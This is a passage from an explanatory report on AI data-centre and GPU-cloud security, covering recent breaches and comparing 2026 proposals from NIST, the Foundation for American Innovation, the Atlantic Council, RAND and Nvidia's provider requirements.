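Even a slow rollout misses faults that cause no visible trouble at first, such as Google's faulty quota check in 2025 or the toolkit update that exposed some machines to NVIDIAScape.

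Strict security can also frustrate users. Some experienced CoreWeave users complain that they cannot use common tools for managing background programs and measuring performance, and they have found awkward workarounds. If a workaround means leaving a long-running program in an unattended login session, the restriction may have only moved the risk to that session.

### What policy proposals would change

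Four proposals from 2026 for securing AI data centres cover different kinds of site and different attackers, so a provider could follow one closely and still neglect the top priority in another.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers AI data centres in general, including those with many tenants. It recommends monitoring how users access data and models, and checking every request, even from inside the network. It also recommends hardware that verifies software before running it, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions such as putting a new model into service. Following its advice on making jobs survive hardware failures would also make patching easier, because operators could take a server offline for an update without stopping the job.

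The July text is an initial draft, and NIST took comments on it until September 25, so the final wording may differ. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have become part of government contracts. The firm also says this one places more of the work on operators than on tenants.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, considers a narrower case: data centres in which a single owner trains its most advanced models. It finds that common security standards were not written for such sites, and recommends adding AI-specific rules to an existing NIST standard, SP 800-53, rather than writing a new one. It would give the strongest protection to the management plane and checkpoint storage. That priority is highly relevant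 to the NHN Cloud breach, in which the intruders compromised a management tool. But the paper offers little guidance on separating tenants, because the data centres it considers have only one.

NIST and FAI also differ on monitoring. Guo and Tomlinson want extensive, real-time records, while FAI warns that methods that work in an ordinary company may be impossible at the speed of an AI cluster's internal network. A provider may have to watch its management systems closely and monitor traffic between GPUs less completely.

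The Atlantic Council is more concerned with what providers tell the public. It points out in a brief that no organisation systematically checks whether a flaw found at one cloud also exists at others, and that providers often say nothing about flaws that customers do not have to fix themselves. It wants the US government to collect and publish better data on cloud flaws, set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, and revive a board that investigated major breaches until it was dissolved in early 2025. The new board would be able to demand evidence.

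Of the four proposals, this one deals most directly with shared flaws. Such a board could have asked NHN Cloud's counterpart in the United States which driver flaw the intruders used, then warned everyone else who ran that driver. However, early publication also informs attackers while many machines are still unpatched.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a new type of data centre designed to withstand the most capable state attackers. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the design of the most important components does what it should. RAND believes this is possible with existing technology, but accepts that the software would have to stay fixed and that outside connections would be limited. It recommends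 the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

RAND's approach relies on keeping software and connections to a minimum rather than on patching quickly, so the operator should rarely need an urgent patch. A commercial GPU cloud could not work this way, because its customers bring their own software and expect to change it daily.

Nvidia's requirements may affect neoclouds sooner than any of these, because a provider that wants Nvidia as a customer has to meet them. They are also more specific, requiring a provider to begin work on a critical outage within 15 minutes and report a confirmed breach within 24 hours. Nvidia tests compliance where it can and otherwise relies on providers to grade themselves. It also requires them to fix critical flaws within a set time, but leaves the number of days to each contract.
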